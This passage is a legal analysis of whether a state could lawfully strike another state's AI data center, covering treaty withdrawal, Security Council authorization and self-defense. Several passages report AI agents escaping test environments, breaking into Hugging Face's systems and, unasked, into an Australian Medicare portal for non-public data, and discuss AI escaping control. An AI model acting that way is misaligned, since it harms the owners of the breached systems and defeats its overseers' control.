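Leaving the treaty would take longer than State A's four months. The draft requires twelve months' notice, so if State B gave notice today, it would still be a party when its company finished the model. Buchan and Tsagourias hold that a treaty binds a departing state until its withdrawal is complete. On that view, State B's consent would last throughout the training run. According to Just Security, a notice of withdrawal that also rejected any strike would revoke the consent immediately, even though State B's other obligations continued. If the treaty instead required the four months' notice that Finke recommends, it would stop binding State B at about the time the model was ready.

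A government that wants to leave quickly may not accept the notice period. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately, but the bloc insisted on the one year's notice in its treaty and recognized their departure only in January 2025. State B might also claim that a fundamental change of circumstances allowed it to withdraw. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention's narrow rule, which requires that the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that the rule might apply if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. That would be hard to argue under MIRI's draft, which expressly provides for dangerous AI work by non-parties.

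Once its withdrawal takes effect, State B is a third state, but Article XV(4) of the draft still exposes it to Protective Actions. The best defense of this clause is that State B accepted it while still a party. Withdrawal normally ends a state's obligations under a treaty, but the Vienna Convention lets the treaty provide otherwise. The Energy Charter Treaty, for instance, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a country leaves.

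However, the draft does not clearly create such a duty. It describes a state that has withdrawn as "therefore a non-Party" and applies Article XII to it on that basis, although non-parties have not consented to the treaty. The promise not to treat strikes as aggression covers only parties, and Article XV does not extend it to states that have left. The commentary says that such a state forgoes its right to AI infrastructure "in the eyes of all parties," but State B is no longer a party by then.

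The drafters could fix the wording by having each party consent to strikes for, say, ten years after it leaves the treaty. But that clause would be much harder to justify than the investment clause. Under the investment clause, a state may owe compensation to foreign investors, whereas this clause would leave State B unable to protect its territory from attack, with no treaty left to withdraw from. If a state can revoke its consent to force at any time, leaving the treaty is about as clear a revocation as it can give.

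The sanctions on North Korea, the drafters' precedent, came from the Security Council and not from the treaty that North Korea had left, so they do not show that a state's consent to a treaty still binds it after it withdraws. North Korea is also not a clear case of withdrawal, since Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognize its departure as legitimate. State B would still be a UN member after leaving the AI treaty, so the Council could act against it without any consent in that treaty.

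## Whether the Security Council could authorize a strike

Only the Security Council could make it lawful to strike a state that has neither agreed to a strike nor attacked anyone. Its decisions bind every UN member, including those that have not joined an AI treaty.

### From a finding to an airstrike

State A would first ask the Council to determine under Article 39 that the training run was a threat to the peace. The Council could then call on State B to pause the run under Article 40, which covers provisional measures. Under Article 41 it could order State B to admit inspectors and order other countries to stop selling chips to State B, and under Article 42 it could authorize an airstrike. A permanent member that dislikes any of these resolutions can abstain without its abstention counting as a veto, a practice the ICJ accepted in 1971.

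The Council went through most of these steps after Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. It demanded a withdrawal that day and imposed sanctions four days later. On November 29, in Resolution 678, it authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by January 15. China abstained. The Council took almost four months to authorize force, which is all the time State A has, even though it was responding to the conquest of a UN member.

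"All necessary means" is the Council's usual phrase for authorizing force, and states have often disagreed over what it permits. In 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. Both later complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow the government. A resolution on State B could avoid some of these disputes by naming the data center, allowing states only to disable it, and expiring on a fixed date.

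### How far "threat to the peace" stretches

The Council has applied the term to much more than the threat of invasion. In Resolution 1540, passed unanimously in April 2004, it affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. A Pakistani scientist's network had recently been exposed for selling nuclear technology, and members worried that terrorists might buy it next. The Council required every state to pass and enforce laws barring non-state actors from acquiring such weapons. This duty applies even to countries that never joined the NPT.

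Some governments objected that the Council was legislating for the whole world without a treaty. They also feared that someone would treat the resolution as permission to attack. Britain assured them that the resolution authorized no enforcement action, which would require a new Council decision.

Resolution 2177, from September 2014, departs further from the traditional idea of a threat. The Council determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no government or armed group had caused it. The disease had killed more than 2,000 people, and members feared it would undo the recovery of countries recently at war. The Council asked governments to send help and lift travel restrictions, but it imposed no sanctions.

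An AI project could qualify as a threat to the peace by analogy with both resolutions. Resolution 1540 concerns private actors who might obtain the means to kill on a large scale, and the Council adopted it before any of them had done so. The Ebola resolution addressed a danger that crossed borders and that nobody intended. State A similarly fears that a private company's project might do enormous harm everywhere, perhaps against the company's wishes.

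The analogy is weaker on evidence. Nobody in 2004 disputed what a nuclear weapon could do, and Ebola was already killing people by the time of Resolution 2177. State A would be asking the Council to act on a forecast that some experts reject. But this would mainly make it harder to win votes, because the Charter sets no standard of proof for an Article 39 finding. In 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described a threat to the peace as more of a political concept than a legal one, though it held that the Council must stay within the UN's purposes and principles. A finding that a training run might kill a large part of humanity would almost certainly fall within them.

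Article 39 is therefore much easier for State A to satisfy than Article 51, and it does not even require wrongdoing by State B.

### What the Council has said about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken said at the second meeting that AI could threaten international peace and security. His wording was close to that of Article 39, but his examples included cyberattacks and surveillance by repressive governments. South Korea chaired a third debate in September 2025, where members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level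 debate on artificial intelligence*.

The Council meeting most relevant to a data center strike, held on September 23, 2026, was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). France called the meeting after a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

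Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, later explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that models acting outside the limits set by their designers are a real threat, and that France thought the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This argument resembles the reasoning behind Resolution 1540, so it would probably be the easier of the two to turn into an Article 39 finding.

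Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But Bengio has no vote, and several governments that could veto a resolution were much less receptive:

- The United States opposed even milder measures. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*, quote White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure".
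- Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by China's state news agency.
- China was friendlier to the UN. Ambassador Fu Cong wanted it to be the main channel for governing AI and called for better regulation and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology.

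A government can hold any of these positions and still vote for a strike in an emergency. But these positions make the Council unlikely to agree on a training limit in advance, and without an agreed limit, State A would have to persuade the Council from scratch.

The Council returned to the subject on November 24, 2026, in a debate on conflict resolution and new technology. Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to keep technological competition from destabilizing international peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Council members had also set up an informal expert group on technology, which first met six days before the debate. The Council has not made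 an Article 39 finding about AI.

### Sanctions on North Korea and Iran

In the nuclear cases, the Council has tended to act slowly and stop short of authorizing force, even when it agreed that a program was dangerous. After the IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, the Council only called on North Korea to honor its obligations and reconsider leaving the NPT. It did not impose sanctions until October 2006, in Resolution 1718, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Council found a "clear threat" to peace and banned trade in heavy weapons and nuclear goods. It specified that it was acting under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, and that any additional measures would need further decisions.

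The sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing five more nuclear weapons by 2017. The Council repeatedly tightened the sanctions but never authorized force.

The Council first demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. In December, about ten months after the IAEA referred Iran to the Council, Resolution 1737 imposed sanctions under Article 41. Resolution 1929 added an embargo on heavy weapons in 2010, and its preamble stressed that nothing in the resolution compelled states to use or threaten force.

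Iran maintained that the NPT gave it a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. The Council required it to suspend enrichment without deciding whether it was right. The Council could likewise order State B to halt a training run that no treaty forbids. If State B refused, it would violate the Charter, and State A could return to the Council with a stronger case.

State A could argue that sanctions would be too slow, and Article 42 would let the Council authorize a strike without trying them first. But Russia and China had insisted on the references to Article 41 so that no one could later claim that the Council had authorized a war, as they had seen happen with Iraq.

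### Iraq and the claim of a revived authorization

After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons work. The IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would carry out inspections and supervise the destruction. In the final paragraph, the Council reserved for itself any further steps needed to implement the resolution.

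Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. In January 1993, after the Council's president had declared Iraq in material breach and warned of serious consequences, American, British and French aircraft bombed air defenses in southern Iraq. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that Resolution 678, the 1990 authorization to use force, gave the raid a mandate. A few days later, American cruise missiles hit an industrial complex near Baghdad that had made equipment for Iraq's nuclear program. These attacks are the best precedent for the theory that the 1990 authorization could revive whenever Iraq broke the ceasefire.

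The theory met more resistance in 1998. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM that autumn, and the Council condemned this in Resolution 1205 as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687 but did not authorize force. On December 16, while the Council was discussing a critical report from UNSCOM's chairman, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox. They bombed about a hundred targets over four days and argued that Resolution 678 still allowed them to use force. Russia and China condemned the attack and denied that individual members could decide to enforce the Council's resolutions. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and inspections resumed only in November 2002.

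*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, as a precedent for Protective Actions. But the United States and the United Kingdom decided on that bombing without a new Security Council vote, so it is weak evidence that states may use force to enforce inspections.

The dispute was most acute over Resolution 1441, which the Council passed unanimously on November 8, 2002. It found Iraq in material breach of Resolution 687, gave it "a final opportunity to comply", and again warned of serious consequences. It directed inspectors to report any further obstruction to the Council, which would meet to consider the situation. The American ambassador said the text contained no "hidden triggers" for force but did not stop a state from acting to enforce UN resolutions. China, France and Russia declared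 jointly that the resolution ruled out any automatic use of force.

In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution on Iraq. They withdrew their draft on March 17 because they lacked the votes and France had threatened a veto. The invasion began three days later.

Britain made the fullest legal argument. Its attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, reasoned that Resolution 687 had suspended the authority to use force in Resolution 678 without ending it. He argued that a material breach of the ceasefire revived that authority, and that the Council had found such a breach in Resolution 1441. He added that the Council had agreed only to "consider" any further breach and had not said that another decision was necessary. Ten days before he published this view, Goldsmith had advised confidentially that a reasonable case existed but that a second resolution would be the safest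 legal course.

Most states and international lawyers rejected the argument. The Council had passed Resolution 678 to free Kuwait, and by 2003 Kuwait had been free for twelve years. The resolution also mentioned restoring peace in the area, but few members in 1990 would have understood that as permission to overthrow Iraq's government. Resolution 687 left further steps to the Council, so individual states could not declare the ceasefire over. And a meeting to consider a breach would have little purpose if states were already free to invade. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called the war illegal in 2004, and a Dutch official inquiry found in 2010 that the war had no adequate legal mandate.

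The revival theory would also let any one permanent member stop the Council from ending an old authorization to use force. If authorizations never expire, the Council can end one only by passing another resolution, which that member can veto. States would then have good reason never to authorize force.

State A could not use the theory even if it were correct. The American and British argument depended on an earlier resolution that plainly authorized force against Iraq, and the Council has passed nothing comparable on AI. If the Council ordered State B to stop training and State B ignored the order, State A would still need a resolution under Article 42.

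### Who could block the resolution

The United States and China could each veto a strike on its own data centers, so the Council could not authorize the attacks that MAIM is mainly about, in which one of the two disables the other's project.

A permanent member could also use its veto to protect other countries. The United States has often vetoed resolutions on Israel. In 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. Yudkowsky gives North Korea as an example of a country whose data center the United States and China might jointly threaten to bomb, but Russia would probably object now. The United States might also veto a strike on the data center in State B if American companies owned it.

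State A could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In its 1950 *Uniting for Peace* resolution, the Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when a veto prevents the Council from acting. But on the usual view, the Assembly's recommendations cannot make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful. They would give State A political support and might help it persuade other countries to impose sanctions.

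The Council has found one way to limit future vetoes. When it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it provided that the old sanctions would return after a complaint of serious noncompliance unless it voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, though Russia and China refused to accept the result. The Council could write a similar clause for AI, but all five permanent members would have to accept it at the start. They would be far more reluctant to accept one for airstrikes than for sanctions.

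### The Baruch Plan's attempt to remove the veto

The United States tried to solve this problem for nuclear weapons in 1946, when no other country had them. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. A state that violated the rules would face swift and certain punishment. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. Much of his plan came from an earlier American report, which had not included this demand.

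In a memorandum that July, American officials also suggested that the treaty define "armed attack" to include certain preparations for atomic war, so that states could respond in self-defense without going through the Council. MIRI's draft invokes self-defense for a similar purpose but does not define the term.

The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, with the Council enforcing the ban under its ordinary rules. The Soviet government had reason to be suspicious, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and American allies would have outnumbered Soviet ones on the new authority. The Commission approved the plan's main ideas in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the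 Council's approval of the Commission's reports in 1948 and tested its own bomb the next year.

Baruch's proposal failed because the state that most needed to accept it expected to be its target. A rule that removed the veto for AI violations would face the same problem with at least two states. But the United States and China might agree on a treaty like MIRI's, which makes them its joint leaders. Neither would then have much reason to veto a strike on a non-party that both feared, and State A would have to win over only Britain, France and Russia among the permanent members. Council authorization is most plausible in that situation, where State A also could not rely on treaty consent because the target is not a party.

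Such a treaty could also revive part of Baruch's idea without amending the Charter. The permanent members that joined could promise not to veto action against a confirmed violator, much as France has proposed that they not use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A veto that broke this promise would probably still block the resolution, but the government that cast it would be violating the treaty.

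## Whether developing superintelligence can trigger the right of self-defense

If a permanent member vetoed the resolution, State A could still claim self-defense, which does not require a Security Council vote. MIRI's draft treaty and MAIM's defenders, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, rely on this claim. To succeed, State A would have to identify an armed attack, show that its strike was necessary and proportionate, and report the strike to the Council immediately.

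### What the Court has required

The International Court of Justice set a high threshold for an armed attack in *Nicaragua*. In 1983 and 1984 the United States attacked Nicaraguan ports, a naval base and patrol boats, and the Court held by twelve votes to three that these attacks were an unlawful use of force. The United States had argued that it was helping El Salvador defend itself, because Nicaragua was arming rebels there. The Court answered that giving rebels weapons or logistical support may be unlawful but is not an armed attack.

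The United States does not accept this threshold. According to Roscini, it treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing. This view would not help State A, because training a model is not a use of force at all.

The 2005 *Armed Activities* judgment is closer to State A's problem. Uganda had sent troops deep into eastern Congo and said it was defending itself against rebels based there. But an internal paper by its high command gave Uganda's "legitimate security interests" as the reason for the operation and mentioned no attack that had already occurred. The Court called these aims essentially preventative. It held that Article 51 does not let a state use force outside the article's strict limits to protect its security interests, and that a worried state has other means, in particular the Security Council.

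The Court also remarked that Uganda had not reported to the Council the events that it said required self-defense. State A could easily avoid that mistake by sending a letter on the day of the strike. But if State A reported only a danger to its security from State B's model, it would repeat Uganda's larger mistake of not naming an attack.

### How early a state may act

Since State B has not attacked anyone, State A's claim depends on how far ahead of an attack a state may act. Lawyers usually start with a British raid in December 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, was bringing them supplies. British forces crossed to the American side at night and set the boat on fire, and at least one American died.

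In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that even a justified act must not be unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard the following year but maintained that the raid had met it.

The *Caroline* is an odd precedent for anticipatory self-defense, because the rebels were already fighting and international law did not yet ban war. But the Nuremberg tribunal still quoted Webster's formula when it rejected Germany's defense that it had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The tribunal found that the German planners had at most wanted to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date. State A would be in a similar position, and with four months left it could hardly say that it had no moment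 for deliberation.

States disagree about whether even the *Caroline* formula survived the Charter, which preserves self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Other governments think a state may act once an attack is imminent. The ICJ expressed no view in *Nicaragua* or *Armed Activities*, because neither the United States nor Uganda had claimed to be responding to an anticipated attack. O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, calls the question unsettled and notes that states have no common definition of "imminent".

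If the law allows anticipatory self-defense at all, Roscini prefers a strict version, under which the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives. A much wider version allows a state to strike during its "last window of opportunity" to stop an almost certain attack, however far off that attack is.

The Bethlehem principles are the best-known statement of the wider reading. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published them in 2012 in his own name, not on behalf of any government, and mainly with terrorist groups in mind. They treat imminence as a judgment based on several factors:

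- how immediate and how probable the attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much damage it would do
- whether the defender is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

Britain and Australia endorsed this approach in 2017. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts only four governments that have claimed a right to act in the last window: those two, the United States and probably Israel. It contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which may overstate the opposition, since a joint declaration is weak evidence of what each member would say if it felt threatened. But four states cannot change customary law for everyone else, so the wider reading is probably not the law. It is still worth applying to State A, whose claim has no chance under the stricter readings.

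### If State B might use superintelligence to dominate

State A may fear that State B will keep control of the finished model and use it to subdue its rivals. Under the last-window test, State A may act in self-defense only if State B is capable of launching an armed attack and has decided to launch one, and State A needs to act now or lose the chance to defend itself effectively. Michael Schmitt, a leading defender of the test, set out these elements in 2022 when he rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine.

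State A can make a serious argument only about the need to act now. State B lacks the capability, because the model is unfinished and nobody has built the weapons it might design. State A also has no evidence that State B has decided to attack. A company in State B wants to train a model, and the government has allowed it.

Schmitt later relaxed the test in a way that would help State A. Writing about Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, he argued that a state's likely acquisition of a nuclear weapon in the near term could substitute for actual capability, especially if the state could then hide the weapon underground. Opinio Juris objects that "near-term" could mean a week, a month or a year, and that the test has become loose enough to justify almost anything. Under Schmitt's relaxed test, four months might count as near-term.

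State A would still have to prove that State B had decided to attack. Völkerrechtsblog describes the broader theory of imminence as requiring an intention "irrevocably made", which is more than a hostile attitude. State A's inability to trust State B is not evidence of such a decision. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use ASI only peacefully. They are probably right, but that only explains why State A would be afraid.

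Some writers would treat capability alone as enough to trigger the right of self-defense. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*, describe how some governments treat the ability to enrich uranium as a pressing danger in itself because a nuclear weapon's consequences would be so severe. They warn that this reasoning would let powerful states justify attacks by their own assessments of their security. Israel made a similar argument about Iraq's Osirak reactor.

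The case law of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) weighs against treating a capability as an attack. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found that no rule limits how heavily a sovereign state may arm itself, except rules it has accepted. In the nuclear weapons case, several governments cited this finding to argue that they could use such weapons unless a rule forbade it, and others replied that the finding was only about possessing arms (International Court of Justice, 1996). On either reading, the finding covers State B, which is at most acquiring a capability. If State B had joined an AI treaty, it would have accepted a limit and could be in breach, but the breach would still not be an armed attack.

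State B might also dominate without using force. With far better AI, it could take over export markets, attract other countries' allies and outspend every rival on defense. State A might lose most of its influence as a result, but that would not give it a right of self-defense, whereas a cyberweapon that disabled its power grid would.

### If the AI might escape control

The other danger is that nobody controls the finished model and it harms State A. State A would not need to prove that State B was hostile, and other governments might find its fear more reasonable because they would be in danger too. But State A would find it even harder to say who was attacking it.

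State B's government is the obvious candidate, but international law does not treat everything that happens on a state's territory as that state's act. A private company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, gave the company governmental authority, or later adopted the conduct as its own. The control test is demanding. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select their targets. But the Court did not attribute the contras' abuses of civilians to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. If State B only licensed the data center and supplied cheap electricity, it would be much less involved than the United States was.

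Attribution would be easier if State B's army ran the project. Even then, an accident would lack the intent that people normally associate with an attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ gave weight to the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its mines specifically at the United States. Writers disagree about whether this makes intent a general requirement, but governments also tend to treat accidents differently from deliberate attacks. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Attribution was simple because the missile belonged to India's armed forces. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not retaliate, though restraint was easier because nobody had died.

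State B may have broken a different rule by letting the company take the risk. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ confirmed that states must ensure activities under their jurisdiction or control respect the environment of other states. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm.

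If they are right, State A could demand that State B regulate the project and could take countermeasures short of force if State B refused. But a failure to regulate is not an armed attack. Precaution also means acting before the evidence is complete, whereas self-defense, even under the last-window test, permits force only when an attack is almost certain. State A might plead necessity instead, but that is a legal excuse separate from self-defense, with its own conditions.

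State A could try to treat the AI itself as the attacker. Article 51 does not say that the armed attack must come from a state, and several governments have used force against armed groups in countries they considered "unable or unwilling" to stop them. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) examines this doctrine alongside approaches that depend on attributing the group's attack to a state. In *Armed Activities*, the ICJ found no proof that Congo's government was behind the rebel raids and declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces alone.

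An AI that had escaped and was wrecking State A's infrastructure would resemble an armed group in that it would be causing harm from inside State B without being State B's agent. But armed groups consist of people with purposes and a command structure, and no court has treated software as the author of an armed attack. In State A's case, the AI does not yet exist, so it cannot form an intention to attack.

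### How Australia treated the Medicare breach

In a smaller incident on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. Without being asked to, it then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not email the Australian government until September 10.

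*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach unacceptable and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. His government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. It responded as a government would to a careless company, and did not treat the breach as an armed attack or as an act of the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

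Australia is one of the few countries that take the wider view of imminence, so its choice is of some interest. But the breach would have fallen far short of an armed attack whoever was behind it. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Albanese's statement that nobody was believed to have obtained personal information. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted data. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what Australia would do if an agent shut down its hospitals.

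Much of the American discussion of that summer's incidents has also been about who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It also quotes law professor Anat Lior, who thinks AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility.

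### Necessity and proportionality

Even if State A could identify an armed attack, it would have to show that only force could stop that attack. With four months left, State A can still talk to State B, ask the Security Council to act, and organize sanctions or a cutoff of chips. Its case would improve as the deadline approached and these measures failed, or if State B refused outright to discuss the project.

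Proportionality would probably be the easiest requirement for State A to meet. A single conventional strike on one building, after a warning that lets the staff leave, is modest compared with most uses of force. But State A might also want to destroy State B's chip factories and power plants to keep the company from starting again. In *Armed Activities*, the ICJ observed that Uganda's seizure of towns and airports many hundreds of kilometers from its border did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids it had cited as justification. A campaign against State B's whole technology industry would invite the same criticism.

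### A harm that nobody could undo

State A's lawyers would do best to challenge the timing rule itself. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, asks why the law should forbid force just because an attack is not yet close, when that force is, by assumption, the only way a person can survive. He focuses mainly on domestic law, but Articles of War's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* makes a similar argument about states and concludes that necessity should be the test instead of timing.

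Superintelligence fits this argument better than almost any earlier weapon. State A can deter a rival that has nuclear weapons by threatening to retaliate, so it still has options after the rival acquires them. If State B gained a strategic monopoly, or lost control of an AI that nobody could stop, State A might have no later chance to act. The harm could also be total and permanent. State A's case is therefore about as strong as it could be on two of Bethlehem's factors, the scale of the damage and the chance of another opportunity to prevent it.

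The argument's weakness is its assumption that, as in Allhoff's case, an attack will come unless the defender uses force. State A knows only that a training run is under way, and it infers from a contested forecast that disaster will follow. The imminence rule also helps keep states from acting on bad predictions, because troops or missiles are usually visible when an attack is close. If a terrible enough outcome could make up for missing evidence, State A could justify bombing almost any advanced laboratory. State B could apply the same reasoning to State A's own AI projects and strike first.

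A panel appointed by Kofi Annan considered nearly the same problem in 2004. Its example was a state that acquires the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent, but poses no imminent threat. The panel concluded that anyone with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". This answer will not satisfy a government that expects a veto and believes its people will die, but it explains why most states prefer a rule that might fail in an extreme case to an exception any state could invoke.

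Grimal and Pollard also challenge the timing rule in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They propose that international law let an AI authorize self-defense against a grave threat of force that is not yet imminent. They imagine a machine that can calculate in 2021 whether force will be a last resort against a threat that materializes in 2029, much as a chess engine evaluates an endgame from the opening. The machine would also weigh the consequences after the conflict and could act early if that would do less harm overall.

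Their proposal concerns an AI that decides whether to use force, not one that is the target. They also focus mainly on propaganda and other influence operations, and they acknowledge that international law generally does not permit pre-emptive self-defense now. State A might borrow their idea that a good enough forecast could replace closeness in time. But it would need a forecaster with a proven record on models more capable than any that exist, and no one can have that record before such models are built. Roscini is skeptical of the whole approach because necessity and proportionality depend so much on context that they would be very hard to turn into code.

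### What the Court left open in 1996

State A would almost certainly cite the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court found that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It then said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it.

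The passage gives State A some support. The Court referred to every state's fundamental right to survival, and half of its judges would not say that a state must accept destruction rather than use the worst weapon available. A future court might be just as reluctant to condemn a government that had plausibly saved its population. Roscini also cites the passage to support measuring proportionality by what is needed to stop an attack, which would favor a conventional strike on one data center.

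However, the Court was unsure only about which weapon a state could use once it was entitled to defend itself. It connected the right to survival to self-defense "in accordance with Article 51". In another paragraph, quoted in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges held unanimously that a threat or use of nuclear weapons is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. One of those requirements is an armed attack, so the judges agreed on the point that State A most needs to avoid.

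The Court's inability to decide also does not amount to permission. Not all seven judges in the minority thought the Court should have given permission, since three of them had voted against the finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, asks more generally whether law restrains a state whose survival is in danger. She finds that some absolute limits remain, but that the victim has considerable freedom to decide what its defense should achieve, what is proportionate and when to stop. This freedom would help State A after an armed attack, but it does not extend to deciding that an attack has happened.

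### Why a treaty clause cannot supply the attack

In Article XII of MIRI's draft, the parties recognize that developing ASI anywhere would threaten all of them. If State B never joined, State A might argue that because so many governments had accepted this statement, State B's training run now counted as an attack on each of them.

A threat is not an armed attack, even if everyone agrees that it is serious. A clause that recognizes a threat may support a case before the Security Council, but it does not change Article 51's requirement of an armed attack for self-defense.

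The drafters could try to fix this by declaring that developing ASI is itself an armed attack, much as American officials suggested in 1946 for preparations for atomic war. Among the parties, this might work as advance consent, with all the difficulties that involves. It could not bind State B, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. State B's protection from force comes from the Charter, and other members cannot reduce it by agreeing among themselves to redefine the Charter's terms. If they could, any alliance could vote to treat a neighbor's missile program or oil embargo as an armed attack.

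*Nicaragua* supports this conclusion. The Court held that a state must declare itself the victim of an armed attack before others may come to its defense, but it did not treat such a declaration as proof and examined for itself whether an attack had taken place. The clause could matter more if nearly every country joined the treaty, including those with advanced AI projects, because it would then be evidence of how states in general understand self-defense. State B could still object that it had never agreed to the clause.

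### Which facts would have to change

State A's self-defense claim would still fail if it had more evidence that the model is dangerous, or proof that State B had broken a treaty, expelled inspectors or doubled the size of the training run, because none of these is an attack. Such facts would help State A show necessity or win votes in the Security Council.

State A would have the clearest case for self-defense if State B's government were already using AI in the data center to do serious physical damage in State A, for example by crashing its power grid and causing many deaths. The data center would then be comparable to an air base from which bombers were taking off. State A would not need to prove anything about superintelligence, because there would already be an armed attack attributable to State B, and the data center would probably be a military target.

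If the attack had not started, State A would need evidence of a decision by State B's government. Suppose State A intercepted an order to use the model to disable State A's nuclear forces as soon as training ended, and State B had already prepared the operation. If training had a day left and State A had no other way to stop the attack, it could make a respectable argument under the *Caroline* formula. If training had four months left, State A would have to rely on the last-window test, which most states reject. Under the strictest reading of Article 51, it would have to wait for the attack to begin in either case.

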